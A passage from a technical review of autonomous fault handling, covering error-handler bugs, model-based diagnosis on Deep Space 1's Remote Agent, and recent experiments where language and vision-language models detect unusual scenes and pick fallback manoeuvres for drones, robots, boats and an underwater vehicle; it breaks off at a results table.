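In 17 of the 48 catastrophic failures, the error handler contained a trivial fault. Some handlers only logged the error, and others shut down the whole system over a minor problem. One contained only a log message and a "TODO" note for code the developer had never written. When the error occurred, that handler left jobs hanging on a cluster of 4,000 computers. In another 11 failures, running the handler once in a test would have exposed the fault.

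Running every handler once is a modest test that would not catch every failure. Of all 198 failures, a single event, such as starting a service or writing a file, was enough to set off only 23%. Half needed two events, and 90% needed no more than three. The order of events usually mattered. Testing one event at a time would therefore miss most of these failures, but a team would not have to try long combinations to find them. Nearly all of the failures could occur on three or fewer computers, so the tests would not need a large installation.

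The remaining 16 catastrophic failures with faulty error handling were closer to unforeseen events, because the developers had not anticipated the situation. In one, a computer with damaged memory read a block of data, wrongly identified it as corrupt and reported this to the central server. It then did the same with the other copies of the block. The server accepted each report and marked the data as permanently lost, although the copies were fine. Accepting such reports made sense when they came from a healthy computer, but the server could have avoided the loss by checking one of the copies itself.

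Simple checks would have found the errors behind 28 of the 48 catastrophic failures. At least in this kind of software, then, better testing would have prevented more of the failures than a system that could reason about new situations.

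## Flight tests of on-board diagnosis and planning

Testing before launch cannot find every fault. When a new one appears in flight, engineers on Earth usually work out the cause while the spacecraft waits in safe mode. Distance slows them down, because a radio signal takes about 8.3 minutes to travel between the Earth and the Sun. The delay to each planet changes as the planets move.

| Planet | One-way delay | Shortest time for a question and an answer |
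|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Jupiter | 33 to 54 minutes | 1.1 to 1.8 hours |
| Saturn | 1.1 to 1.5 hours | 2.2 to 3.1 hours |
| Neptune | 4.0 to 4.3 hours | 8.0 to 8.7 hours |

Contact is also lost when a planet blocks the signal, when other missions are using the large antennas on Earth, or when a spacecraft has to turn its own antenna away to take a picture. Some faults develop too quickly for anyone on Earth to respond. Hitomi's thrusters spun it apart in about half an hour. At Jupiter, a spacecraft with the same fault would break up before the first warning reached Earth.

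On-board software that could diagnose a new fault and plan around it would not have to wait for an answer from the ground, but few missions have flown any. *On-Board Model-Based Fault Diagnosis for Autonomous Proximity Operations* (Schulte and Spencer, 2018) cites Cassini's attitude-control software as a rare example of a system that diagnosed faults in flight.

Part of the reason is that engineers trust what has already flown. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory compared ordinary fault rules with a model-based system for a mission to the Sun. Both could express all the responses the mission needed, and the model-based system had other advantages, such as being easier to review. Schulte and Spencer report that the laboratory kept the rules anyway because of their long flight record. A new method has trouble building such a record if missions choose this way.

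### Where diagnosis ends and planning begins

In *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems*, NASA researcher Bajwa proposes a scale of autonomy for space missions, from level 0, a remotely controlled craft, to level 10, a fleet that coordinates itself. The scale adapts a framework supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but it is not a NASA standard.

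Bajwa calls level 3 "scripted response to failures". A spacecraft at this level diagnoses its own health in real time and enters safe mode if necessary, but still needs an operator's help. Level 4 is the "fault-adaptive vehicle", which compensates for control failures, plans its own trajectory and manages its own resources.

Diagnosis and scripts therefore belong to the same level, which makes sense because a spacecraft can work out which part has failed and then look up a stored response. Diagnosing the fault first could prevent misreadings such as the false trips of Cassini's power switches. It helps less with wrong-state failures, which need planning because the stored action does not suit the situation, even if the diagnosis is right.

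### Two valves and a pressure sensor

As an example of model-based diagnosis, suppose fuel can reach a thruster through valve A or valve B, and a sensor measures the pressure in the pipe between the valves and the thruster. Engineers write a model that lists the modes of each part. A valve can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed, and the sensor can be working or stuck at a low reading. The model also states what follows from each mode, for example that fuel passes through an open valve, and how likely each fault is. The numbers below are invented.

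The program opens A and leaves B closed. If everything works, the pressure should be high, but the sensor reads low. The program searches for combinations of modes that would explain the low reading.

```
command:    open A, keep B closed
predicted:  high pressure
measured:   low pressure

explanation                               chance beforehand
A stuck closed                            1 in 100
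sensor stuck low                          1 in 500
A stuck closed and sensor stuck low       1 in 50,000
```

The contradiction comes from assuming that A and the sensor both work, so the program can discard every combination that includes both assumptions without checking each of B's modes. It then considers the remaining combinations in order of probability. Given the low reading, there is about an 83% chance that only A is stuck and a 17% chance that only the sensor is.

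Next, the program searches the same model for the simplest command that would get fuel to the thruster. If A is stuck closed, opening B is enough. Opening B also tests the diagnosis. If the pressure reading rises, the sensor can't be stuck. If it stays low, a stuck valve A no longer explains the readings by itself, and a stuck sensor is about 20 times as likely as two stuck valves.

A script for this thruster might also open valve B after a low pressure reading. If the reading stayed low, the script might then mark both valves as broken and trigger safe mode. That would be a mistake if valve A were stuck closed and the sensor were stuck low, because the thruster would still work through valve B.

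The diagnosis program can find this pair of faults if its model includes an accelerometer. When only A is open, the spacecraft does not accelerate, so no fuel is flowing. When B is open as well, the spacecraft accelerates, so fuel is flowing and the low pressure reading must be wrong. Unless the accelerometer is faulty too, only the third explanation in the list fits all the readings. The program keeps using B and ignores the pressure sensor, although nobody wrote a rule for that combination of faults.

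Livingstone, which NASA flew on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft in 1999, is a diagnosis program of this kind. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that Livingstone's model covered 57 components, including 12 power switches with seven modes each. Together, the components had about 3 × 10³⁰ combinations of modes, but the engineers had to describe only a dozen component types and how the components were connected.

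The descriptions were deliberately rough. For a thruster, the model gave the direction of its push but not the exact force. This was enough to infer which thruster had failed from the direction the spacecraft drifted, and the model did not need changing whenever somebody measured the force more precisely.

### Faults that the model leaves out

Suppose the fuel pipe in the example freezes. The pressure stays low and the spacecraft does not accelerate, whichever valve is open. If the model contains only the valves and the two instruments, the most likely explanation the program can find is that both valves are stuck closed. It might then stop using a thruster that needed only a heater. A longer search would not help, because no combination in the model includes ice.

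Livingstone's designers reduced this problem by giving nearly every component an extra mode called "unknown", which is consistent with any behaviour. If no listed fault fits the readings, the program can still diagnose an unforeseen failure in a component. However, the unknown mode does not predict what the component will do next, so usually the only remedy is to stop relying on that component. The mode also may not help with the frozen pipe, since two stuck valves fit the readings and the search could find that explanation first.

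The model included no failure modes for the three power buses because the designers considered a bus failure too unlikely and too deadly to be worth diagnosing.

Livingstone also depended on ordinary monitors, which converted each measurement into a label such as low, nominal or high. People had to set the limits between the labels in advance, so a wrong limit like Lunar Trailblazer's would have given Livingstone wrong labels too.

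### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

The Deep Space 1 mission tested 12 new technologies, including an ion engine and a software package called Remote Agent. Remote Agent combined Livingstone with a planner, which turned goals into a schedule, and an executive, which carried it out.

Operators could set goals instead of sending detailed commands. For the experiment, the goals were to spend an hour a day on navigation and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The planner worked out that navigation required pictures of certain asteroids and that the spacecraft had to turn to point its camera at them. It also had to respect limits, such as the 2,416 watts the engine needed and the steady direction the spacecraft had to hold while the engine ran.

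When a reading contradicted its prediction, Livingstone suggested a repair, such as resetting a device, and the executive tried it while the schedule continued. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the schedule, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new schedule that allowed for the broken part.

Repairs can interfere with each other, as the responses on Lunar Trailblazer did. On Deep Space 1, the motors that aimed the engine shared an electronics board with the motors that turned the solar panels. Resetting the board to fix the engine's motors temporarily disabled control of the panels. Bernard and colleagues therefore argue that the recovery software has to check the whole schedule before attempting a repair.

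The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a schedule on the spacecraft's 20 MHz computer. A radio signal travels from Earth to Mars and back in less time, so ground staff with a schedule ready to send could have been quicker. A modern processor would cut the planning time considerably, but the spacecraft would still need a safe state in which to wait for the new schedule.

The engineers tested Remote Agent with four simulated faults by feeding it false readings.

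| Simulated fault | What Remote Agent did |
|---|---|
| The camera's power switch stuck on | Tried several times to switch it off, then made a new schedule with the camera left on |
| A device stopped communicating | Reset the device's connection to the data bus |
| A sensor gave a wrong reading | Identified the sensor, and not the device it measured, as the faulty part |
| A thruster valve stuck closed | Switched to a way of steering that did not need the valve |

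McHale compares the sensor problem to a warning light, which can mean trouble in the engine or in the sensor that triggers the light, and reports that Remote Agent correctly told the two apart. In the thruster case, Livingstone could narrow the fault down only to one of two valves, but this was enough because the same steering change worked for either.

### The deadlock

The experiment began at 11:04 a.m. California time on Monday 17 May 1999, when Deep Space 1 was about 96 million kilometres from Earth and signals took a little over five minutes to travel between them. The planner's designers soon became worried because it was searching in a different order from the one they had seen on the ground. They later found that the spacecraft's file of target asteroids differed from theirs, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem and its schedule was correct.

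Remote Agent then handled the stuck camera switch, made its new schedule, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the ground team realised that Remote Agent had not switched the engine off as planned. The software was still running and the spacecraft was in no apparent danger, but the schedule had stopped advancing.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) traces the halt to a race condition, an error that appears only when two parts of a program act in a particular order. Two processes in the executive ended up waiting for each other, which programmers call a deadlock. In a typical case, one process checks for a signal, finds none and prepares to wait for it. If the other process sends the signal just before the wait begins, the first process misses it and waits forever. Programmers prevent this by making the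 check and the start of the wait a single uninterruptible step, but the executive's code lacked this protection in one place.

The engineers used simple commands to get information from the executive until they had enough, and SpaceDaily (1999) reports that they sent the order to stop at 4:10 p.m. They found the error that afternoon and wrote a correction. Overnight, they designed and tested a six-hour experiment to cover the remaining objectives, roughly 30% of the total.

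The mission's managers approved the new experiment but refused to send the correction, because it had not been tested enough. They thought a second deadlock within six hours was very unlikely, and the team prepared a procedure in case it happened. The deadlock did not recur, and on Friday Remote Agent dealt with the other three simulated faults.

The deadlock had not occurred in thousands of opportunities on the ground. But even 3,000 runs without a deadlock show only that the chance per run is probably below 1 in 1,000, and a long mission offers many more than 3,000 opportunities for one to occur.

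A model checker, a program that explores the possible orders of events in a simplified version of the software, had already found errors of this type. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that the checker found five in the executive early in the project, and that the developers agreed testing would have missed them. The error that stopped the flight was identical to one of the five but was in a different part of the software.

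### How much the experiment proves

Remote Agent was tested on a real spacecraft, with a slow processor, limited memory and live flight software. Most research on diagnosis lacks such a test. The experiment met all its objectives, as JPL announced in *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), but each objective was a demonstration, such as making a new schedule after a failure, and required only one success.

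Four correct responses to four faults are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would pass four tests in a row one time in 16. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) describes a system designed to operate very reliably over long periods, but it was in charge for only about 35 hours and was stuck for at least nine of them.

The simulated faults were also probably easier to diagnose than real ones. The engineers chose readings that matched their understanding of each fault, and they had built the model from the same understanding. A real valve might stick halfway or fail only when cold.

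The mission's managers also restricted what Remote Agent could do. They were worried about the camera's temperature and did not want anyone to switch it off. The simulated stuck switch gave Remote Agent a reason to leave the camera on for the whole two-day experiment.

Early tests of the planner assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour, and in certain situations the planner ran out of time before it found a schedule. The team arranged the two-day experiment to avoid the worst of these situations. The planner might have to restart at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. The team could not test them all, so they picked 88 around the points where the shape of the schedule would change. They estimated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of starting times, or roughly 14 minutes out of the two days.

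Two real problems occurred during the experiment, and Remote Agent diagnosed neither. One was the deadlock in its own executive. The other came on Friday, when a message about the state of the ion engine was lost between the flight software and Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's record no longer matched the engine's actual state. The mismatch was harmless. Bernard and colleagues write that the engineers knew lost messages could cause trouble, and that resending each reading periodically would have avoided the problem.

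A third real problem would have been a better test, but Remote Agent was not running when it occurred. On 6 May, 11 days before the experiment, a problem put Deep Space 1 into a safe state. The ground team took about a week to recover the spacecraft, around three times the average in JPL's records of safe modes. Nobody knows whether Remote Agent would have shortened the delay.

Scripted responses remained in place throughout the experiment. The engineers set Remote Agent's limits slightly tighter than those of the ordinary fault protection, so that Remote Agent would react first. If it did not fix the fault quickly enough, the ordinary fault protection would shut it down and take over. The ground team could also switch it off with one command. These precautions are a good reason to think the experiment was safe, but with them in place, it did not test whether a spacecraft could rely on reasoning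 alone.

### Later systems

In 2004 NASA tested diagnosis by an improved version, Livingstone 2, on the satellite Earth Observing-1, again with simulated faults. The satellite also ran the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, whose planner chose what to observe. Aaseng, Do and colleagues (2023) point out in *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management* that this planner did not manage faults, and neither did T-REX, a similar system for underwater robots. JPL later evaluated a planner called MEXEC on the small ASTERIA space telescope mission. MEXEC's response to any fault was to stop and clear the current plan.

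Most recent autonomy in space also deals with a spacecraft's surroundings rather than its faults. In *Space AI*, Wang (2025) cites Mars rovers that navigate rough ground, Starlink satellites that avoid collisions and Falcon 9 boosters that steer themselves to a landing. In July 2025, JPL tested software on the CogniSAT-6 satellite that checked for clouds ahead and decided where to point the camera. Such systems have a much longer flight record than on-board diagnosis, but that record is not evidence that they can diagnose their own faults, such as why a rover's wheel has stopped.

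Schulte and Spencer tested diagnosis in flight on multi-rotor drones, and in simulation for a spacecraft that has to catch a capsule of Martian samples. When their software detects a problem, it runs a separate check for each fault on a list of possible faults and starts the response to any it confirms. The separate checks let it distinguish faults that look the same at first. If the problem occurs close to the capsule, where a collision is possible, the software moves the spacecraft away before it attempts a diagnosis. Because engineers have to write every check and response, the method is closer to a well-organised set of scripts than to Livingstone's search, and it cannot diagnose a fault that is not on the list.

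Aaseng and colleagues built a prototype that combines diagnosis and planning, as Remote Agent did, for the Gateway, a station NASA was planning near the Moon. They tested it on simulated failures of the main engine before an important burn. The prototype tries to repair each fault up to three times before treating it as permanent. The engine has two independent control paths, and if it loses both, the prototype switches to weaker back-up engines, which need an hour for a burn that takes the main engine four minutes.

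The longer burn affects the rest of the schedule because it prolongs a period of unusual temperatures, and the station needs at least ten hours before the next such period. In one test, this moved an experiment outside its slot with a large antenna on Earth, and the planner dropped the experiment's data transmission. A script could easily switch engines, but it would be much harder to write the right schedule for every moment the engine might fail.

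The prototype produced a correct schedule in all seven scenarios. The scenarios were favourable, though, because the model was built so that the software could always identify the exact fault, and each fault had a stored repair. The software also ruled out every fault covered by a passed test, so a test that passed by mistake could have eliminated the real cause.

If the readings fit several faults, engineers would have to choose a repair for each possible set of candidate faults, and Aaseng and colleagues expect the number of sets to become "formidable". They suggest, as one alternative, basing the repair on the function the spacecraft has lost, whatever the cause. American nuclear plants reorganised their emergency procedures this way after Three Mile Island.

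## Experiments with models that choose a fallback manoeuvre

Remote Agent and the Gateway prototype dealt with broken parts, but a robot can also go wrong when every part works, because its software misinterprets the scene. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples from Tesla cars, both involving scenes a human driver would have understood. Unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck made the Autopilot system switch itself off, and pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards made cars brake for no reason.

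The simplest protection is a monitor that detects unfamiliar scenes and triggers a scripted fallback. A delivery drone might abandon its planned landing and fly to a preset car park, which is dangerous if the car park is full of people or on fire. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 tested whether language models, which learn from huge collections of text, could choose a better fallback. Rohan Sinha and Marco Pavone of Stanford University worked on all three, so the studies are not independent.

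### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

In all three designs, the fallback starts only when an alarm sounds. The alarm has to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the system's training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) compares two boundaries. One encloses the operational design domain, the conditions in which the designers claim the system is safe. The other encloses what the trained model has learned, which only approximates that domain. For a car designed for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may not have learned the sign if few training pictures showed it.

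A detector that flags unfamiliar scenes can raise an alarm over something new but harmless, and it can miss a danger in a scene that looks ordinary.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a fast monitor that uses text to detect unusual scenes. Software describes the camera view in words, and an embedding model converts the description into a list of numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. The monitor compares each new description with those from the robot's earlier, normal operation, and raises an alarm if even the closest match is weak. It can do this 20 times a second. On three sets of written scenes, it was more accurate than asking GPT-4 whether the scene was normal, provided that the stored descriptions covered enough of the ordinary objects.

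The threshold for a weak match lets 95% of the normal descriptions pass, so about one normal scene in 20 should raise a false alarm. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) tested the same method on pictures taken from ships. The method detected all ten scenes edited to include a hazard, such as a burning dock, and raised false alarms on about four of 100 normal pictures.

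Ten detections are weak evidence, since a monitor that missed a quarter of all hazards would still catch ten in a row about one time in 18. The false alarms are a bigger problem. The monitor checked a picture every one to two seconds, so a false-alarm rate of 4% means 72 to 144 false alarms an hour. These would probably come in runs, because a harbour looks much the same from one second to the next, so the usual remedy of waiting for several alarms in a row would remove few of them.

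Hodge and colleagues recommend that designers set a target for false alarms and detections together, because a monitor can easily improve on one while getting worse on the other. They also cite a comparison of 20 detection methods in which mislabelled training data made detection worse in ways that were hard to predict. Many of the methods could not distinguish a new kind of object from a familiar one that the system had misclassified.

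### Choosing among prepared landing places

After the fast alarm, Sinha and colleagues' system, AESOP, gives the description of the scene to a larger language model. The model either lets the robot continue or picks one of several recovery regions that engineers prepared, such as a field or a car park. While the model runs, a planner keeps every region it could pick within reach, usually by slowing the robot down.

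In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP's drone always reached the region the model had chosen, while an earlier planner that ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23%. These results don't show whether the model chose the right region. In a separate test on written scenes, GPT-4 judged correctly 90% of the time whether an unusual scene called for a fallback. It did this by reasoning step by step, which took about 19 seconds on average when Sinha and colleagues timed it for their real drone, compared with the 1.5 seconds allowed in the simulation.

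AESOP also has the same weakness as a scripted landing place. The model can choose the field over the car park, but the planner does not check what is in the field or on the way there.

### Building a fallback from prepared parts

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FORTRESS. It does the slow reasoning while the robot is still operating normally, then builds the route during the emergency.

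FORTRESS first prepares a set of places to go. Engineers write general strategies, such as landing on an empty flat roof. From time to time, the system sends the camera image to a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, and asks it to point to such roofs. FORTRESS converts the points into positions in space and stores them. Some of the suggestions are bad, for example too close to people or cars, so the system needs a separate check for danger.

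For that check, another model lists general types of failure that the robot might meet, such as "near human" or "high temperature". An embedding model converts each type into numbers, along with many descriptions of scenes the robot is known to handle safely. FORTRESS then measures how far each safe description is from each failure type:

```
d(e, φ) = 1 − (e · φ) / (|e| |φ|)

e:  embedding of a scene description
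φ:  embedding of a failure type
```

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A small distance d therefore means that the scene and the failure type are close in meaning. For each type, FORTRESS sets a threshold Δ, the largest distance that still leaves nearly all the safe descriptions at least that far away. During an emergency, it gives each place x a hazard value:

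```
θ(x) = Δ − d(e(x), φ)

e(x):      embedding of the objects detected near x
θ(x) > 0:  unsafe, closer to the failure type than nearly all safe scenes
```

Here is an example with invented distances for the failure type "worker injury", with a threshold of 0.40.

```
objects nearby         distance    hazard value
ladder                 0.46        −0.06    safe
person                 0.43        −0.03    safe
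person on a ladder     0.31        +0.09    unsafe
```

In observations from ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction, the hazard check classed a person and a ladder as safe separately. It flagged a person on a ladder as a risk of worker injury, because the robot might have knocked the person off. The check's safe data contained no similar danger.

Finally, a planner looks for the path whose worst moment is least bad:

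```
choose the path τ that minimises   max   max   θ_h(x)
                                    h   x in τ

h:  every failure type, plus collision with an obstacle
```

The path must start at the robot's position, end at a stored goal and stay there, and be physically possible for the robot to follow. Suppose one path is very safe except for a point near a fire, where the hazard value is +0.05, and a longer path never exceeds −0.02. The planner takes the longer path because its highest hazard value is lower. If the planner compared averages instead, it could choose a path that is mostly safe but briefly passes through flames.

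Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so FORTRESS grows a tree of short random steps from the robot's position and discards any step into an unsafe place. If it finds no safe path to one goal, it tries the next goal and then the next strategy. A drone with no safe roof in range would need another fallback.

On a small on-board computer, checking a description took 0.011 seconds and planning a path took 1.28 seconds on average. The preparations each took 4 to 16 seconds. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini needed about three seconds to judge a single description, which is too slow for a planner that must check many points along many possible paths.

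### How accurate FORTRESS was

Ganai and colleagues compared these hazard checks with asking a language model directly whether each scene was safe. They used written scenes for a boat and a road vehicle, and real observations from the ANYmal. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe scenes detected and the share of safe scenes judged safe, so guessing would score 50%.

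| Method | Boat | Road vehicle | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| Asking GPT-4o | 76% | 61% | 64% |
| Asking o3-mini | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| Asking o4-mini | 76% | 86% | 85% |

FORTRESS's clearest advantage is its speed. A different version of it scores highest on each of the three tests, but an engineer has to choose the embedding model before the robot meets the danger. Averaged over the tests, the version using Voyage AI's embedding model scores 86% and o3-mini 84%, while the other two versions of FORTRESS score about 80%. On the ANYmal, the only test with a real robot, two of the three versions scored lower than both o3-mini and o4-mini.

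Balanced accuracy also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. On the ANYmal, the best version of FORTRESS missed 18% of the unsafe scenes and wrongly rejected 2% of the safe ones, while o4-mini missed no unsafe scenes but wrongly rejected 30% of the safe ones. If the robot has plenty of safe places to go and can wait for o4-mini's answer, o4-mini's errors are preferable.

In a simulated city, FORTRESS planned safe landings on roofs more than 90% of the time. It failed only when every roof had something unsafe on it. Ganai and colleagues adapted two earlier systems, AESOP and Safe-Lang, for comparison. The adapted AESOP avoided collisions but planned paths to unsafe places, such as a roof with a party on it. Safe-Lang kept four metres from every detected object, harmless or not, and often found no path. Neither system was designed for this task, so the comparison mainly shows that FORTRESS's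 hazard check is useful.

They also flew a real four-rotor drone among model buildings. One roof was on fire, one had a ladder and caution tape, and one was a car park with two vehicles. The two safer roofs were an empty one and one with a garden, and the drone landed on the garden roof. The flight showed that the parts work together on a real aircraft, but one landing is not enough to estimate reliability. Motion-capture cameras also gave the drone its exact position, which they could not do over a city.

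Both of these tests began after the alarm, so they leave out any hazard that the alarm would have missed.

### Numbered manoeuvres for a boat

Christensen and colleagues gave the model less freedom because they wanted to meet the International Maritime Organization's draft code for autonomous ships. In 2024, the draft required a predefined fallback and an operator who can take control at any time. Experiments on inland vessels suggest that operators need more than 20 seconds to take control even in simple situations, and the boat has to stay safe in the meantime.

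When the alarm sounds, software marks the water in the camera picture and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay clear of everything else. It numbers them and adds option 0, station-keeping (holding position). A vision-language model then returns the number of one option, with a few words on what is in the picture and why it matters. If the model answers too late or in the wrong format, or if no path is clear, the boat holds position.

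The test set had 40 harbour scenes, ten for each of four hazards. The pictures of a diver's flag and of a person in the water were real. For fires and warning signs, an image model added the hazard to real pictures. At least 11 people rated each scene, marking every option they found acceptable and the one they thought best. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of the raters accepted it, and up to three options could count as best.

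| Method | Acceptable choice | Best choice | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 27 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 16 seconds |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 24 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 7 seconds |
| Always hold position | 18 of 40 | 15 of 40 | None |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 20 of 40 | 5 of 40 | None |

The GPT-5 rows use the majority of three answers, or hold position if all three differ. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error are wide, at 52% to 80% for the best model's acceptable choices and 31% to 60% for always holding position. The best model was selected from 21 models and settings by its score on these same scenes, so that score is probably slightly too high. It made an acceptable choice in nine more scenes than the scripted default, but the best choice in only four more, and its choice was still unacceptable in about a third of the scenes.

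The models were better at describing a scene than at choosing a path through it. The best score was 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 for recognising the hazard, its implications and a sensible general response. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds. GPT-5 graded the descriptions against short answers written by people, without being shown which company's model had written each one. GPT-5 models scored highest, but the grader may have favoured answers similar to its own.

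Most of the failures involved small or unusual objects. In the study by Christensen and colleagues, the worst quarter of the descriptions included 64% of those for the diver's flag and 30% of those for a person in the water, but only 1% of those for fire. Models often mistook the flag or the person for a buoy. Some then gave sensible-sounding advice, such as slowing down, without noticing the hazard. The models had the most trouble with the real hazards, so the edited scenes may have made the task look easier than it is. All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recognise such objects more reliably.

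For the ten fire scenes, the researchers also simulated the boat's movement at one knot. After a minute, the model's choices had moved the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, while keeping straight on had moved it 4.3 metres closer. But one scene, in which the boat moved 19.5 metres away, accounts for more than half of the model's average gain. After ten seconds, the boat was on average slightly closer to the fire than if it had held position.

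The team then ran the system five times on a five-metre boat, using a diver's flag on a blue buoy and raising the alarm by hand. In the run they describe in detail, the model recognised the flag and chose a path up the middle of the channel, away from the buoy. All five operators took over and brought the boat safely to the dock, although three had never driven one. Several found the model's explanation too long to read at that moment.

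The model took about 30 seconds to answer, by which time an operator might already have taken over. At its normal speed of two knots, the boat would travel about 30 metres in that time. The method avoids this problem by assuming that the boat starts at rest. A moving boat would need a scripted response, such as stopping, until the model answered.

### Lists at a higher level

These systems still depend on lists that people or models write before the event. In FORTRESS, engineers write the fallback strategies, and a language model usually writes the failure types. In the maritime system, engineers decide what kinds of path the software may offer. All the paths are straight and lead forwards, so the boat cannot back away, even if that would be safest. The human raters chose from the same options, so their agreement with the model does not rule out a better manoeuvre outside those options.

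Ganai and colleagues accept that they use lists, but argue that a list can be short if its entries are general. They think most dangerous scenes, however much the details vary, belong to "a limited number of abstract, anticipated modes". A burning roof, a burning car and a burning boat, for example, all belong to the high-temperature mode. In Ashby's terms, each entry has a large k because it covers many disturbances, as does each of the six safety functions in American nuclear plants.

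Some of their results support this. They asked several language models for up to 50 types of failure that a drone might meet in a city, and tested how well the growing lists separated safe scenes from unsafe ones. With the best embedding models, the score rose above 0.9 and then levelled off, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The extra types did not make the scores noticeably worse, although longer lists could have caused many more false alarms, since one matching type is enough to mark a place as unsafe. If each type wrongly flagged 5% of safe scenes, independently of the others, ten types would flag 40% of them and 50 types would flag 92%.

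A list can also be too general. When the researchers replaced the failure types with the single word "safe" and measured how close each scene was to that word, balanced accuracy fell to between 50% and 63%.

However, a score that levels off on a fixed set of scenes shows only that the list covers those scenes. The researchers also wrote the unsafe scenes or placed the hazards in the room, and people who have general dangers in mind tend to invent examples of them. For the ANYmal, the list included chemical spills, entanglement and worker injury, and the hazards included a spill, loose cables and a person on a ladder. A better test would use dangers collected by people who had not seen the list, such as those in accident reports. The request for drone failures also excluded faults in the drone itself, so the lists would not cover a failure like Hitomi's reversed thrusters.

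Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, try to rely less on such preparation. Their system, CORE, works out what is safe while the robot is operating, without a map prepared in advance. For example, a robot may need a different route through the same hallway when it is crowded or during an emergency.

Even a complete list of dangers would not help if the description of the scene left out the danger. A model that mistakes a diver's flag for a buoy has no basis for inferring that divers are nearby. The Cruise car in San Francisco had a similar problem, because its software had lost track of the pedestrian by the time the car pulled over. "Near human" is an obvious failure type to list, but it could have helped only if the description of the scene had included a person near the car.

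FORTRESS would also have had trouble choosing what to do next. Its formula includes the robot's starting point in every path, so if the robot starts in danger, no path counts as safe. Ganai and colleagues leave the case of a robot already in an accident to future work. The Cruise car needed to stay where it was, which would have been an option for FORTRESS only if someone had put it on the list of strategies.

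## Experiments with language models that diagnose a fault and decide

FORTRESS and the harbour system choose where a robot should go, assuming it can still steer. A damaged robot first has to work out what is wrong with it and whether it can carry on. Remote Agent did this with an explicit model of the spacecraft's parts. Researchers have tested whether a language model can do the same from sensor readings and general engineering knowledge, without anyone describing the fault in advance.

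### A battery that slides forward

Autonomous underwater vehicles can spend days out of radio contact, sometimes under ice. Halba, Cooper and Bellingham (2026), in *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery*, simulated such a vehicle with a fault its scripts did not cover. Conventional software steers the vehicle. When a monitor raises an alarm, the software sends a language model the mission's goals, recent sensor readings and the state of the motors and fins. The model returns a ranked list of possible causes and a new mission file that either continues or aborts the mission.

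The fault comes from a real vehicle of the same general type. Its battery slid forward, and the nose dropped by more than 30 degrees even though the tail fin was opposing the drop with maximum force.

A submerged vehicle hangs from its centre of buoyancy, the point where the water's upward push acts. The centre of gravity normally lies directly below that point, which keeps the vehicle level. If some weight moves forward, the nose drops until the centre of gravity is directly below again:

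```
tan(nose-down angle) = forward shift / vertical distance between the centres
```

If the vertical distance were 5 centimetres (an invented figure), a 5-centimetre shift would tip the vehicle by 45 degrees, and a half-centimetre shift would tip it by about 6 degrees.

The elevator, a horizontal fin at the tail, can push the nose back up. However, it turns only 30 degrees each way, and its force grows roughly with the square of the vehicle's speed. In the simulation, the elevator could hold the nose up against a shift of at most 0.040 metres during the descent, at 1.45 metres per second. At the slower cruising speed of 1.13 metres per second, the limit was 0.024 metres. The authority ratio compares the actual shift with this limit:

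```
authority ratio = forward shift / largest shift the elevator can hold
```

| Phase | Elevator's limit | Shift | Authority ratio | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 0.024 m | 0.005 m | 0.21 | Continue |
| Cruise | 0.024 m | 0.050 m | 2.08 | Abort |
| Descent | 0.040 m | 0.005 m | 0.13 | Continue |
| Descent | 0.040 m | 0.050 m | 1.25 | Abort |

If the ratio is below 1, the elevator can correct the tilt and the mission can continue. If it is above 1, the elevator reaches its stop, the nose stays down, and the vehicle drives itself deeper. It then has to drop a weight and float up, which doesn't require the elevator.

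### What the models diagnosed and decided

Halba and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, a leading OpenAI model, and three smaller models that can run on one desktop graphics card. Each model had 120 trials, ten for each combination of three prompt versions, two sizes of weight shift and two mission phases. A diagnosis counted as correct if the model listed a weight shift among its top three causes. A language model from another company scored the diagnoses, and a program checked the decisions against the simulated physics.

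| Model | Correct cause in top three | Small shift, cruise | Small shift, descent | Large shift, cruise | Large shift, descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
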